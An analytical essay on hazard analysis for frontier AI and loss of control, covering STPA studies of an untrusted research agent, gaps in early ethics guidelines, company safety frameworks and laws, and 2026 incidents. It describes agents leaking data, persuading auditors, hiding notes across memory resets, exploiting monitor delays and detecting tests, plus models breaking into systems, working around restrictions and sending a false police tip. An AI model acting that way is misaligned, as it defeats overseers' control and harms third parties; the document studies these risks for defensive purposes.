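*Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (Mylius, 2025) analyses an agent that runs research experiments inside an AI company. The agent can edit code and browse the web, and nobody knows whether it is trustworthy. The safeguards include a weaker AI monitor that the company trusts, a second monitor that is a copy of the agent, a human auditor, and a team that can shut the agent down. Mylius took the set-up from a paper by Tomek Korbak and colleagues, who sketched how a company might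 argue that such an agent will not leak secret code.

Of 18 hazards, Mylius concentrated on one, the agent sending sensitive data outside the company, and developed four scenarios for it. In one, the team detects an attempted leak but delays the shutdown because of pressure to finish important research, and the security staff lack the authority to insist on it. In another, the agent persuades the auditor that malicious code is harmless, and nobody checks the auditor's decision. In a third, the agent hides notes to itself in files it is allowed to edit, which lets it carry a plan across memory resets. In the last, an ordinary bug makes the memory reset ineffective.

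Mylius concludes that STPA can identify causes that unstructured methods may miss. The evidence is modest, because Korbak and colleagues did not intend their sketch to be exhaustive, and no second team analysed the same set-up with a different method. Mylius accepts that other systematic methods might have produced similar results. The analysis covers only one threat and no real deployment.

Companies could also object that STPA is slow and subjective. Mylius answers the first objection by citing a trial at Google, where two engineers working part-time for five months found defects in the company's services. Finding them earlier would probably have prevented at least four major incidents. Mylius answers the second objection by arguing that expert judgement may be the best option when data are scarce. Mylius recommends that AI companies start with a similar trial on a single threat, and track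 its cost and whether it reveals anything new.

In June 2026, Carlucci and colleagues published a broader analysis of a coding agent at an imaginary AI developer, which they reconstructed from public documents. They first explain why they did not use other methods. To model a risk quantitatively, analysts have to break the path to harm into steps and give each a probability. Analysts can draw on a standard catalogue of attack steps and decades of data for cyberattacks, but loss of control has no agreed breakdown, no catastrophic event has occurred, and tests of models' tendency to misbehave are too immature to provide the probabilities.

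Carlucci and colleagues rejected fault trees because the method traces harm to failed parts and assumes a clear triggering event, which gradual loss of control may not have. They thought FMEA was less suited to risks that come from interactions between parts. They also considered HAZOP, the industrial technique behind the assessment of the robot Ari. Engineers using HAZOP apply guidewords such as "more" and "less" to each part of a process. The technique assumes that every part has a clear purpose and that no part is working against the others.

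They used three methods instead. With STPA, they found that a command to stop the agent can work perfectly but come too late because an alert sat in a queue or someone had to wait for approval. OpenAI's monitoring has a delay of about 30 minutes, according to the documents they used. At a plausible rate of one action every five seconds, an agent would complete about 360 actions in that time.

Analysts use STECA, a related method for systems early in design, to find missing controllers and feedback. Carlucci and colleagues applied it to developers' published safety documents and found about 50 places where the descriptions of control were incomplete or inconsistent. For instance, the documents identify who can expand a model's internal deployment before a full audit, but not who can reduce it. Someone may well have that authority without the public knowing.

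The third method, the Functional Resonance Analysis Method (FRAM), is for harm that arises from normal variation in people's work. Carlucci and colleagues describe how exceptions to permissions could pile up while staff remove alert rules that have never caught anything and reviewers face more and more code. Each change is reasonable, but the same pressures push them all in the same direction, until the safeguards miss the same problems. This is another shared cause and a form of gradual delegation, and it doesn't require the agent to do anything wrong.

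Carlucci and colleagues had no access to any company's operating records, so they could not confirm that the hazards they found occur in practice. They acknowledge that other analysts might have drawn the system differently and found different hazards, and that some of their scenarios started as suggestions from a language model. They also chose not to rank the hazards, because they had no data on frequency or severity. The main drawback of avoiding probabilities is that a company ends up with a long list of things that could go wrong and no way to tell which to fix first. FRAM also assumes that everyone is doing their best under imperfect conditions, so it isn't suitable for an agent that is deliberately evading its monitors.

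Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues (2025) dealt with that case more directly in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control*, which includes a table of AI-specific causes that analysts can use as prompts. One entry describes a system that has goals its designers didn't intend and obeys commands, including the kill switch, only when they don't interfere with those goals. STPA can accommodate this resistance to correction fairly easily because analysts have always included people in their diagrams, and people can deceive and disobey too. Barrett and colleagues compare the problem to a chief executive's task of controlling an organisation of thousands, which is in some ways far more intelligent than any one person. They admit that an AI system might act much faster and deceive on a much larger scale.

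Hazard analysis can describe such a system without making it controllable. Barrett and colleagues don't try to solve alignment, the problem of giving a system the goals its designers intend, and they say it is an open question whether their framework applies to AGI. If nobody can control a system, analysts have no effective control structure to draw. Barrett and colleagues reply that the analysis could still show designers that they shouldn't build the system, which would be valuable as long as the company was prepared to act on it.

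### Did the tools exist all along?

STPA is older than frontier AI. Leveson published a book on the underlying theory in 2012, and by 2013 MIT was teaching both the basic method and a security version, STPA-Sec (Thomas, 2013, *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis*). The STPA handbook came out in March 2018, between the second draft and the first edition of *Ethically Aligned Design*. The people writing standards for autonomous systems therefore had access to a method that covers software, people and organisations and treats accidents as failures of control.

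Carlucci and colleagues note that documents on aircraft security and on road vehicles refer to STPA. The road-vehicle document, ISO/PAS 21448, covers harm that cars can cause while working as intended, so at least one standards committee accepted that a system can be dangerous without a fault.

It is less clear that STPA would have led anyone to consider resistance to correction. For a care robot of 2016, it would probably have revealed late stops, failed handovers and perhaps a carer who no longer knew how to use the emergency switch. To consider a robot that works against its own stop button, an analyst would have had to suppose that the robot might have a reason to do so. The IEEE's AGI committee had given that reason in its 2016 chapter, and analysts could have used STPA to work out the consequences, but someone had to combine the two. The earliest proposal Mylius cites for using STPA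 on AI dates from 2022.

So the lack of a method doesn't explain the omission well, at least for describing the hazard. But engineers' not using STPA for this purpose doesn't show that they were indifferent to loss of control. Mylius reports that the safety frameworks of the leading AI companies mentioned workshops, internal discussions and expert forecasts, but no systematic method for identifying hazards. These companies were already worried about loss of control, unlike most of the engineers who wrote the earlier standards, but neither group used STPA to look for it, though STPA would not have given them a probability.

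## How rarely was loss of control mentioned, and why?

STPA was available by 2018, so a missing method doesn't explain why engineers wrote so little about loss of control. The available counts come from surveys of AI ethics guidelines, the shorter and less formal documents that companies, governments and professional societies published alongside the standards. These guidelines rarely mentioned loss of control, although one well-known survey overstates this by reporting no mentions at all.

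### What the surveys counted

*Linking Artificial Intelligence Principles* (Zeng, Lu and Huangfu, 2018) searched 27 sets of principles for keywords on ten topics, including AGI and superintelligence. Most of the sets did not cover that topic. This result is useful because Zeng and colleagues chose in advance to look for it. But they excluded technical standards and robotics principles from their sample, and they included only the general principles from the IEEE's 2017 draft, not its AGI chapter.

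Jobin, Ienca and Vayena (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence*, instead drew their categories from the 84 documents they read. None of the resulting 11 principles is about keeping control of a system. The nearest is non-maleficence, or avoiding harm, but in the documents harm mostly meant discrimination, violations of privacy or bodily injury. One code under this heading, "non-subversion", probably comes from a principle that people who control advanced AI should not use it to subvert civic life.

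*The Ethics of AI Ethics* (Hagendorff, 2020) compared 22 major guidelines, and *Worldwide AI Ethics* (Corrêa, Galvão and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 200 documents. The percentages for the larger survey come from a Lab Manager summary.

| Survey | Sample | Most common principles | Closest to loss of control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zeng and colleagues | 27 sets of principles | Not ranked here | AGI and superintelligence, missing from most |
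| Jobin and colleagues | 84 documents | Transparency (73), justice and fairness (68) | Non-maleficence (60) |
| Hagendorff | 22 guidelines | Privacy (18), fairness (18), accountability (17) | Human oversight, control and auditing (12) |
| Corrêa and colleagues | 200 documents from 37 countries | Transparency (82.5%), security (78%), justice (75.5%) | Not among the top five |

*Principled Artificial Intelligence* (2020), a review of 36 documents by Jessica Fjeld and colleagues at Harvard, found the theme "human control of technology" in 69% of them. Much of this theme concerned people's ability to have an automated decision reviewed, or to opt out of one. A bank could satisfy such a guideline by having an employee check every loan application its software rejects, without asking whether the software would resist being changed.

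These surveys are not fully independent, because Ryan and Stahl took 82 of their 91 sets of guidelines from Jobin and colleagues and used the same categories. Broad categories can also hide relevant passages. The Public Voice, a coalition of civil-society groups, included a "termination obligation" in its 2018 guidelines for systems that people can no longer control, and the EU's High-Level Expert Group asked in 2019 for a stop button or a procedure to abort an operation. The surveys also describe a short period. Jobin and colleagues found that 88% of their documents had appeared after 2016, and according to *Technology as uncharted territory* (2024), publication peaked around 2018.

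### Exceptions to "none"

In the survey's preprint, Hagendorff (2019) wrote that none of the 21 guidelines then in the sample discussed a malevolent AGI or existential threats, and called this the "most striking" omission. The claim can't be right, because the sample included the IEEE's 2016 draft, which had a seven-page chapter on AGI. It also included the Asilomar principles and OpenAI's Charter, a 441-word document largely about AGI.

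The Future of Life Institute published the Asilomar principles in January 2017, after a conference in California. Three of the 23 bear directly on loss of control: people should choose whether and how to delegate decisions to AI systems, catastrophic or existential risks require planning in proportion to their expected impact, and systems designed to improve or copy themselves recursively need strict safety and control measures. None of the principles requires a system to accept shutdown, but together they are closer to the later frontier frameworks than anything in the robot standards.

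Hagendorff counted a topic only if a guideline discussed it in at least a paragraph, with an exception for short guidelines consisting entirely of brief mentions. At 646 words, the Asilomar principles should have qualified for the exception. In the preprint's table, the 2016 IEEE draft also has no mark for human oversight, although the AGI committee's chapter recommended corrigibility; the 2019 edition does have one. Hagendorff most likely missed the chapter while coding a draft of some 41,000 words, or did not think it belonged under that heading.

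In the published article, Hagendorff removed the sentence about existential threats and wrote that the omission of AGI "can be justified" because the technology is "purely speculative". Hagendorff added that many AI researchers do consider the dangers likely, so guidelines could discuss banning some lines of research. The published version still treats AGI as missing from the guidelines, but on a plain reading, at least three of the 22 address it.

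Engineers also wrote about control outside this sample. Winfield (2019), in *What's the worst that could happen?*, reproduces three laws that Robin Murphy and David Woods proposed in 2009 to replace Asimov's. The third allows a robot to protect its own existence as long as it hands over control smoothly. This law mainly addresses failed handover, but it also makes self-protection conditional on people being able to take over, which is close to what the IEEE's AGI committee wanted seven years later. According to Zeng and colleagues, the general principles in the IEEE's 2017 draft stated that autonomous systems should "always be subordinate to human judgment and control". The sentence is part of an argument against giving machines rights, and the surrounding recommendation does not explain how to keep them subordinate.

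So the premise survives in a weaker form. Loss of control was an unusual subject, and the longest treatments came from a few groups.

### Six explanations

Each of the usual explanations for the omission predicts something about where the subject should and shouldn't appear.

| Explanation | What we should find if it is right |
|---|---|
| Standards are for products with a defined use | The subject is missing from product standards but present in documents not tied to a product |
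| No system of the time could escape correction | Drafters also leave out other hazards of future machines |
| Responsibility rests with people | Documents that stress human responsibility have nothing on machines that resist |
| Consensus removes contested subjects | Drafts contain the subject until objections remove it |
| Engineers wanted to avoid science fiction | Drafters play the subject down even where it is relevant |
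| Committees reflect their members and their members' interests | The subject appears where people who worry about it have seats |

### Toothbrushes and teddy bears

A committee writing requirements for a particular product, such as a robot teddy bear or a robot that lifts patients, has little reason to consider a machine that copies itself to another server. In a 2019 talk on ethical standards, Winfield cited the ISO numbers for toothpaste, toothbrushes and drinking-water sampling to illustrate the idea that standards are infrastructure. A toothbrush has a familiar purpose, so a committee can list what might go wrong with it. Winfield and Winkle likewise specified their robot teddy bear before assessing its risks.

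This explanation fits ISO 13482 and BS 8611 quite well. It also fits the IEEE record, since the committee that did write about resistance to correction was addressing research teams and had no product in mind. But it explains the guidelines poorly, because most of them aren't tied to any product and most still omit loss of control. It also has trouble explaining TS 8200, which applies to AI systems of every kind but still mostly assumes that the system will follow commands.

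### Machines that could not yet escape

The care robots of 2016 could not plan around an off switch, so it was reasonable to leave that possibility out of the standards and spend the effort elsewhere. Nordmann's critique of speculative ethics gave this choice a philosophical defence. The timing also roughly fits this explanation, since developers began to publish safety frameworks in 2023, when models had become much more capable.

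However, drafters did not apply this rule consistently. The ethical guidelines of the Japanese Society for Artificial Intelligence (2017), quoted by Zeng and colleagues, require an AI to follow them as the organization's members do if it is to become "a member or a quasi-member of society". The Montréal Declaration promotes the well-being of all beings able to feel. In 2017, an AI joining society was at least as remote a prospect as an AI resisting shutdown, and arguably more remote.

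The IEEE's AGI committee knew it was writing about future systems, and the IEEE published its chapter twice before the chapter disappeared. The state of the technology also can't explain that disappearance, because AI systems did not become less capable between 2017 and 2019. At most, it explains why nobody treated the missing chapter as urgent.

### Only people are responsible

The EPSRC principles made people the responsible agents and robots their tools. In the same 2019 talk, Winfield condensed the many published sets of principles into three points, the last of which keeps responsibility and accountability with "human designers or operators". The idea of a machine taking control sounds confused to someone who already believes that a machine cannot be an agent.

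In 2017 IBM declared that cognitive systems "will not realistically attain consciousness or independent agency", which are two very different things. The coding agent that used an employee's password did not need to be conscious to do so, and the effect on the company whose file it edited was the same whether or not the agent had "independent agency".

But many people separated the question of whether machines are only tools from the question of whether humans could lose control of them. Murphy and Woods placed the first duty on the humans who deploy a robot, yet still wrote a rule about self-protection and handover. Tony Prescott criticised the EPSRC principles for treating robots as mere tools, but the title of Prescott (2015), *Why artificial intelligence isn’t a threat to humankind*, shows that he had rejected the idea of a threat two years earlier. The belief that only people are responsible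 does little to explain who raised the subject of control, but it probably affected how documents described it. The IEEE's 2019 legal summary, for example, describes control as a matter of who may decide and who is liable.

### What a committee can agree on

Mittelstadt (2019) warned in *Principles alone cannot guarantee ethical AI* that agreement on high-level principles can "hide deep political and normative disagreement". Committee members can agree on a word like "fairness" because each can interpret it differently. A requirement that a system must accept shutdown leaves less room for interpretation, so we might expect a committee seeking consensus to drop it.

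The Asilomar principles don't fit this explanation well. The organisers kept a principle only if at least 90% of attendees agreed with it, a stricter test than the three-quarters an IEEE ballot requires, yet the principles on catastrophic risk and self-improvement passed. The attendees had come to a conference on beneficial AI organised by an institute concerned about such risks, which suggests that the outcome depends more on who votes than on the threshold.

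The need for consensus could also keep a clause out before any vote. An engineer who expects colleagues to object may never propose the clause, leaving no record of a rejection. This explanation is plausible but almost impossible to test from published documents. The IEEE's AGI chapter is a poor test of the formal procedure because *Ethically Aligned Design* never went through a ballot. However, the chapter did have to pass an internal review, which it had not completed by 2019. A contentious chapter might take longer to review, so "timing reasons" could be true and still conceal a disagreement.

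### "Scientists fear revolt of killer robots"

At a British Academy debate in 2017, Alan Winfield described a 2009 phone call from a newspaper journalist about a robot ethics meeting held by AAAI, a professional society for AI researchers. The two agreed that it was a rather dull story of scientists behaving responsibly. That Sunday's headline was "Scientists fear revolt of killer robots", and Winfield spent the next couple of days denying it on the radio. Later in the opening statement, reprinted in Robohub's *Does AI pose a threat to society?* (2017), Winfield called the threat of an out-of-control superintelligence "a fantasy", fit perhaps for a conversation in the pub. Winfield wanted "good old fashioned (and rather dull) safety engineering" and attention to the AIs already deciding on loans.

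Winfield's views matter because he was involved in much of this work. In 2011, two years after the headline, he joined the BSI working group that drafted BS 8611, and he later sat on the executive committee of the IEEE initiative.

Others in the field held the same view. Robohub's *Artificial intelligence is a tool, not a threat* (2014) told readers worried about malevolent AI to relax, and attributed their worry to misunderstandings of how far AI had progressed. At the 2017 debate, according to Prospect's *Does AI pose a threat to society?* (2017), the philosopher Christian List was "not very worried" about superintelligent killer robots. Samantha Payne, who co-founded a company making bionic limbs, thought press stories were a bigger danger to progress than the robots.

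These statements show that prominent people played the subject down, but not whether they did so out of embarrassment. Winfield had technical reasons to doubt that human-level AI was close, and argued in 2019 that the energy required would probably limit progress. During a two-hour game of Go, DeepMind's AlphaGo reportedly used 50,000 times as much energy as its human opponent. Simulating a simple robot's neural network, which had a tenth as many neurons as a nematode worm, took 2,000 times as much energy as the whole worm needs. Winfield also pointed out that researchers had no mathematical theory of intelligence to guide them. AI developers have since got around both obstacles, by paying for the energy and by training general-purpose models without such a theory. But someone who found these arguments convincing in 2019 could have left superintelligence out of a standard for that reason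 alone, without worrying about headlines.

One omission in Winfield's 2019 round-up of ethical principles does look like avoidance. The round-up reproduces the EPSRC principles in full but only numbers 6 to 15 of the Asilomar list, stopping just before the one on human control. Winfield explained that he was extracting a few to compare with the others, and since the others rarely covered control, that may fully explain the omission. A month later, he listed the top three governance issues in AI as the gap between principles and practice, the shortage of women in the field, and the poor quality of many of the jobs AI creates.

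Avoiding the subject also cannot have been a general rule. BSI listed self-learning systems that exceed their remit as a hazard, and the IEEE published a chapter on superintelligence while Winfield was one of the initiative's best-known members.

### Who had a seat

Hagendorff thought guidelines left out AGI because their authors mostly came from computer science, where "real" experts found strong AI "rather absurd". He cites only one source for this view among experts, and in the same passage he concedes that significant parts of the AI community take the danger seriously. There is better support for the narrower claim that the fullest treatments of loss of control appeared when people from organisations devoted to the subject helped write them. Malo Bourgon and Richard Mallah, who chaired the IEEE's AGI committee, both came from such organisations. Mallah's organisation, the Future of Life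 Institute, also organised the Asilomar conference. The OpenAI Charter was written by a company founded to build AGI safely.

This is partly circular, because people who worry about AGI naturally join a committee on AGI. But the organisers first had to decide to create one. As far as the published texts show, BSI and ISO had no comparable committee for their robot standards.

It is much harder to show that members left the subject out because it was against their interests. Hagendorff argues that companies write ethics guidelines partly to persuade lawmakers that binding rules are unnecessary, and that the most common topics are those engineers can already address with technical fixes. Software can help measure bias or protect personal data, but nobody could sell a fix for resistance to shutdown. In the survey by Zeng and colleagues, companies mentioned privacy and security less than other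 publishers did, perhaps because they found these subjects sensitive. This evidence is suggestive, but governments and universities mostly omitted loss of control too, and private companies issued only 19 of the 84 documents that Jobin and colleagues reviewed. A company that wanted to seem important might even have had a reason to mention superintelligence.

Hagendorff counted the women among the guidelines' named authors (41.7%, or 31.3% without the four reports from the AI Now Institute). Researchers could use the same lists of names to identify authors who had published on AI safety, then check whether their documents were more likely to cover loss of control.

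### What the IEEE record can settle

The people who ran the IEEE initiative knew the argument about self-preservation, since they published it twice and collected hundreds of pages of comments on the drafts. The 2019 acknowledgements list both Winfield, a leading sceptic, and Mallah, a co-chair of the AGI committee, as members of the initiative's small executive committee. The idea was also known in the field of responsible innovation. Miles Brundage, then at Arizona State University, reviewed Nick Bostrom's book on superintelligence for the journal *Futures*. His review, *Taking superintelligence seriously* (Brundage, 2015), lists "responsible innovation" among its keywords. Engineers elsewhere may never have come across the argument, though it would not have been hard to find.

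The record contains no evidence of suppression, though this is only weak evidence against it, since nobody would expect an acknowledgements page to reveal such a motive. The stated reason, timing, also applied to the chapter on extended reality, which hardly anyone would want to suppress. Monique Morrow co-chaired the extended reality committee and sat on the executive committee, so a seat on the executive committee was not enough to get a late chapter included.

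The focus on products with a defined use explains most of the gap in the robot standards. For the guidelines and *Ethically Aligned Design*, who the members were mattered most, along with a sincere belief among most of the non-specialists that loss of control was a remote danger. That belief alone doesn't explain the exceptions, but without it the handful of specialists would have had many more allies. The emphasis on human responsibility affected the wording more than the choice of subjects. Members may also have avoided the subject for fear of sounding like science fiction, or dropped it for lack of consensus, but the published record doesn't show whether they were afraid or honestly unconvinced, or whether anyone proposed the subject at all.

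Unpublished records could provide better evidence of why the chapter was removed. The most useful would be the AGI committee's third draft, with the date it reached the IEEE and any reviewers' comments. If the committee missed the deadline, that would be enough to explain the removal. If the chapter arrived on time and reviewers objected to its content, consensus or embarrassment becomes a much more likely explanation, and the comments might show which. Bourgon and Mallah could say what happened to the chapter, as could Raja Chatila and John Havens, the initiative's chair and executive director. It would be worth asking Peter Asaro the same questions about the chapter on autonomous weapons, another controversial subject.

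For BS 8611, the evidence would be the working group's minutes and early hazard lists from 2011 to 2016. We would learn more from a hazard that the group listed and then removed than from one it never considered, especially if someone recorded the reason. ISO committees record comments on drafts and how they dealt with them, so a researcher with access could search the ISO 13482 and TS 8200 files for proposals about systems that resist a stop command. If there are none, the formal voting rules had nothing to filter out. Interviewers would then have to ask committee members whether they had thought of the subject but not raised it, though the members may no longer remember.

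## What do frontier safety frameworks cover, and what do they leave out?

The companies that build the most capable AI models write their own safety frameworks, so they can include a hazard without persuading a standards committee. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all now address loss of control in some form, but they promise less about it than about biological weapons, and they leave out most of the everyday harms that the robot standards cover.

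### Five steps from a risk to a decision

A frontier safety framework is meant to work as a set of if-then rules. In the ideal described by *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025), a company sets a limit on a measurable sign of danger and a matching, measurable standard for its safeguards. If a model passes the limit, the safeguards must meet the standard. If they can't, the company pauses development or release until they do.

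Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) shows how this looks in practice. One of its risks is automated R&D, meaning AI that does the work of AI researchers. Under version 3.4, in effect since July 2026, the steps are roughly these:

1. Name the risk. If AI speeds up AI research, other dangerous abilities could appear faster than anyone can prepare for them.
2. Set a capability threshold. Either Anthropic's models could replace all of its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or AI progress doubles its pace, plausibly because of automation.
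3. Test the models and track the pace of progress.
4. Apply safeguards. For example, Anthropic plans to log all critical development work and have AI search the logs for security threats and worrying behaviour, whether by staff or by AI systems.
5. Decide whether to go on, and publish the reasoning in a Risk Report every three to six months.

The threshold in step 2 is more demanding than it may sound. Doubling the pace means making two normal years of progress in one. In Anthropic's example, computing power and algorithmic efficiency each triple in a normal year, for a ninefold gain. Gains multiply from year to year, so AI would have to improve about 81-fold in one year, not 18-fold. Anthropic revised the definition in April and again in July 2026, and admits that it "has proven difficult to operationalize".

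Step 3 has already led to a disagreement. In August 2026, Anthropic reported that indicators pointed to an acceleration of less than a factor of two. Zinner's *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026) reports that the nonprofit evaluator METR, which had seen the private version of the report, calculated that Anthropic's own figures implied 1.97. Both statements can be true, but they leave rather different impressions. METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but thought those models might plausibly have crossed the threshold already. Zinner adds that most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking the models had not.

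On 10 November, Anthropic told investors in an amended prospectus that it had met the threshold. It based this on what it expected from future models and on its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed in current models. A day earlier, it had written that its newest released model did not meet the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain".

Meeting the threshold triggered the safeguards in step 4 and outside review of Risk Reports, but it did not require Anthropic to stop anything. The company said it was still working out the implications. The maker of a care robot can measure how far the robot travels after a stop command before deciding whether to sell it. Anthropic, by contrast, had to judge a trend from benchmark results that arrive after the research behind them is finished. That is a good reason to let forecasts count, although outsiders can't check forecasts they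 haven't seen.

### What Anthropic promises about sabotage

Anthropic's policy has four thresholds. Two concern chemical and biological weapons, and one concerns automated R&D. The fourth, "misaligned AI systems in high-stakes settings", comes closest to covering resistance to correction. A system meets this threshold when people rely on it heavily, it has extensive access to sensitive assets, and it is capable enough of independent action and subterfuge that it could plausibly commit sabotage that irreversibly and substantially raises the chance of a later global catastrophe.

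Anthropic expects this threshold to apply first inside AI companies. A model that does much of an AI developer's work might influence how its successors are trained, or tamper with evidence about their safety. The coding agent that used an employee's password might therefore meet the threshold at an AI developer, though it probably would not at an ordinary software company.

This threshold covers two of the three conditions that Bengio and colleagues set for active loss of control, capability and opportunity. It does not depend on the third, propensity, which is whether the system shows any sign of a tendency to undermine control. By contrast, one trigger the IEEE's committee proposed in 2016 was a failure of corrigibility. Anthropic's choice is more cautious in one way, because the company has to make its case before anything has gone wrong. But a less capable model that kept resisting correction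 would not meet the threshold.

Anthropic recommends that developers across the industry make a strong argument that their systems will not carry out such sabotage. The argument could draw on limits to what the systems can reach, tests of their abilities, monitoring, and evidence that they lack the inclination to deceive. In its own Risk Reports, Anthropic plans to describe its models' abilities and propensities, its monitoring, and the level of risk. It expects to meet the industry recommendation but won't guarantee this, since models may become better at detecting and manipulating tests. For basic chemical and biological weapons, it promises specific protections and says it will keep those protections at least as strong as they are now.

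In the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic committed to pausing development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level, according to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*. It replaced that commitment with a less demanding one in February 2026, reasoning that if one developer paused while the others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace.

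Anthropic's remaining commitments to delay depend on its competitors. If it has a highly capable model and clear evidence that nobody else will soon have one, it will delay until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained. If all competitors with such models have strong safety measures, it will match those measures, and delay if it has to. Neither commitment applies when a rival with weak safety measures is close behind, yet Anthropic used this situation to justify the change and thinks it likely enough to prepare for. The company says it would still strongly consider a pause in other cases, which leaves the decision to its managers at the time.

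Anthropic's 2023 policy had a threshold for autonomous replication, the ability of a model to copy itself and keep running without help. Of the policy's thresholds, this one most resembled the popular idea of an escaping AI. In October 2024, Anthropic turned it into a "checkpoint" that leads to more testing but no longer automatically triggers stronger safeguards, because the company had decided that the abilities it first had in mind were not dangerous enough to need them. That decision may well have been right, but it shows how much a threshold depends on the developer's judgement at the time.

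Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, sets out its case on misalignment as a series of claims, including that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, that undetected severe misalignment is very unlikely if it would appear in all settings, and that Anthropic's safeguards are "somewhat likely" to prevent catastrophe even if such misalignment exists. This is the kind of layered argument safety engineers use, but it states likelihoods in words rather than numbers.

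Anthropic's assessment relies on evidence about a model's covert abilities and evidence about its alignment, and both are undermined if the model can tell when it is being tested. Anthropic lists this possibility among the limitations. It also includes a review of the assessment by its own model, Claude. Claude might find mistakes that people missed, but its review should not count as an independent check on whether Claude is trustworthy.

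### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has three "tracked categories": biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. Each has a "high" and a "critical" level. OpenAI must have safeguards before it deploys a model that reaches the high level, and must also have them during development if a model reaches the critical level. Loss of control is not a tracked category. Several abilities that would contribute to it, such as self-replication, undermining safeguards and hiding abilities in tests, are "research categories", which OpenAI studies without the same thresholds.

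OpenAI does address misaligned models in its section on safeguards. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* calls this much better than the original framework, which had a single sentence on alignment, but finds the proposed safeguards against misalignment inadequate. It also objects that OpenAI doesn't say how sure the company must be that any safeguard works.

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out critical cyber capabilities in Astra, a model it had not yet released. The company was prepared to act on a danger it could not rule out, without an estimate of how likely that danger was. This avoids some of the difficulty engineers have in estimating probabilities for AI agents, but it leads to false alarms.

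Eleven days later, OpenAI said it was rewriting the framework because it no longer suited the systems the company was building (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*). The company had paused about two weeks of reinforcement learning and put its largest training run on hold. In September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally, this documentation would be a safety case, a structured argument from evidence of the kind used in aviation and nuclear power. OpenAI calls that an aspiration and says AI developers will find it hard to match those industries' rigor.

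Google DeepMind describes loss of control most directly. The September 2025 version of its *Frontier Safety Framework* includes "critical capability levels" for what the company calls instrumental reasoning. A model reaches the first of these levels when it understands its situation and can evade basic oversight well enough that, without further safeguards, the company cannot rule out that the model will significantly undermine human control. The IEEE's AGI committee had the same kind of model in mind when it warned about self-preservation as a means to other goals.

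The main safeguard at this first level is an automated monitor that reads the model's written reasoning. This works only while the reasoning is legible and reflects what the model will do. Google DeepMind says safeguards for models that can scheme in ways such a monitor misses are still being researched. The company also reviews a safety case before it releases a model that has reached a critical level. *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework* (2025) extended these reviews to large internal deployments of models that could greatly accelerate AI research, partly because misaligned models might interfere with people's ability to direct, modify or shut them down.

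### How the idea entered the law

Companies that sign the EU Code of Practice must always consider four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons, loss of control, cyber offence and harmful manipulation. In May 2026, OpenAI published a second document for regulators, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, which has risk tiers for the same four risks. OpenAI (2026) explained that the *Preparedness Framework* remains the foundation, and that the new document shows how the company's practices fit the Code and California's law.

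The Code has changed what OpenAI puts in writing, whether or not it has improved safety. OpenAI gives loss of control its own tier in the document it wrote for regulators, but does not make it a tracked category in the one it wrote for itself. In April 2025, OpenAI removed persuasion from its framework, saying it did not fit the company's criteria for severe harm. The blogger Zvi, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, found this "entirely unpersuasive". Thirteen months later, OpenAI brought back a closely related risk, manipulation, under the name the Code uses.

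The Code also requires signatories to report a serious cybersecurity breach within five days, which expressly includes cases where a model copies its own weights, the numbers that make up the model, to somewhere outside the developer's control. The Commission can now fine a provider that breaks the underlying rules up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers loss of control in its definition of catastrophic risk and in its rules for reporting incidents. It defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident, and it lists a model "evading the control of its frontier developer or user" among the causes. Developers must also report critical safety incidents within 15 days. These include a loss of control that kills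 or injures someone. They also include a model's use of deception to subvert its developer's controls or monitoring, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

The coding agent's developer would probably not have to report the borrowed password, because nobody was hurt and editing one settings file does not make a catastrophe much more likely. If the agent had disabled the company's monitors and hidden it, the case for reporting would be stronger, but the company would still have to judge how much the risk had risen.

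California can fine developers up to $1 million each time they violate their own frameworks, but Stelling and colleagues point out that it is legally unclear what counts as a violation. A prosecutor can more easily check whether a company broke a promise to pause above a stated limit than a promise to "consider" pausing. The law could therefore encourage vague promises unless regulators insist on precise ones.

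New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. According to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026), it requires frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 72 hours. A first violation can cost up to $1 million. GovAI notes that the laws in Europe, California and New York built on the developers' own voluntary frameworks.

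### The incidents of 2026

While OpenAI was testing an unreleased model in July 2026, the model broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. OpenAI had not been monitoring the model because, according to its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, it had underestimated what the model could do. Constantin reports that the monitoring OpenAI has since required for its most capable training runs uses about 20% more computing power and aims to raise an alarm within 30 minutes. The incident also showed that isolated computing environments were not enough to contain such models, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026).

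Anthropic similarly reported in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), published in October, that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, including some run by US government agencies. In most cases, the model had worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Anthropic called the impact minimal but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations. In one case, a Claude model sent a false tip to a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders, as Fortune reported in *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). The police marked the tip as spam but objected that detecting and reporting it had taken two months.

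People soon regained control with little difficulty, so Bengio and colleagues would not count any of this as loss of control. But it does show that operators could not reliably direct the models.

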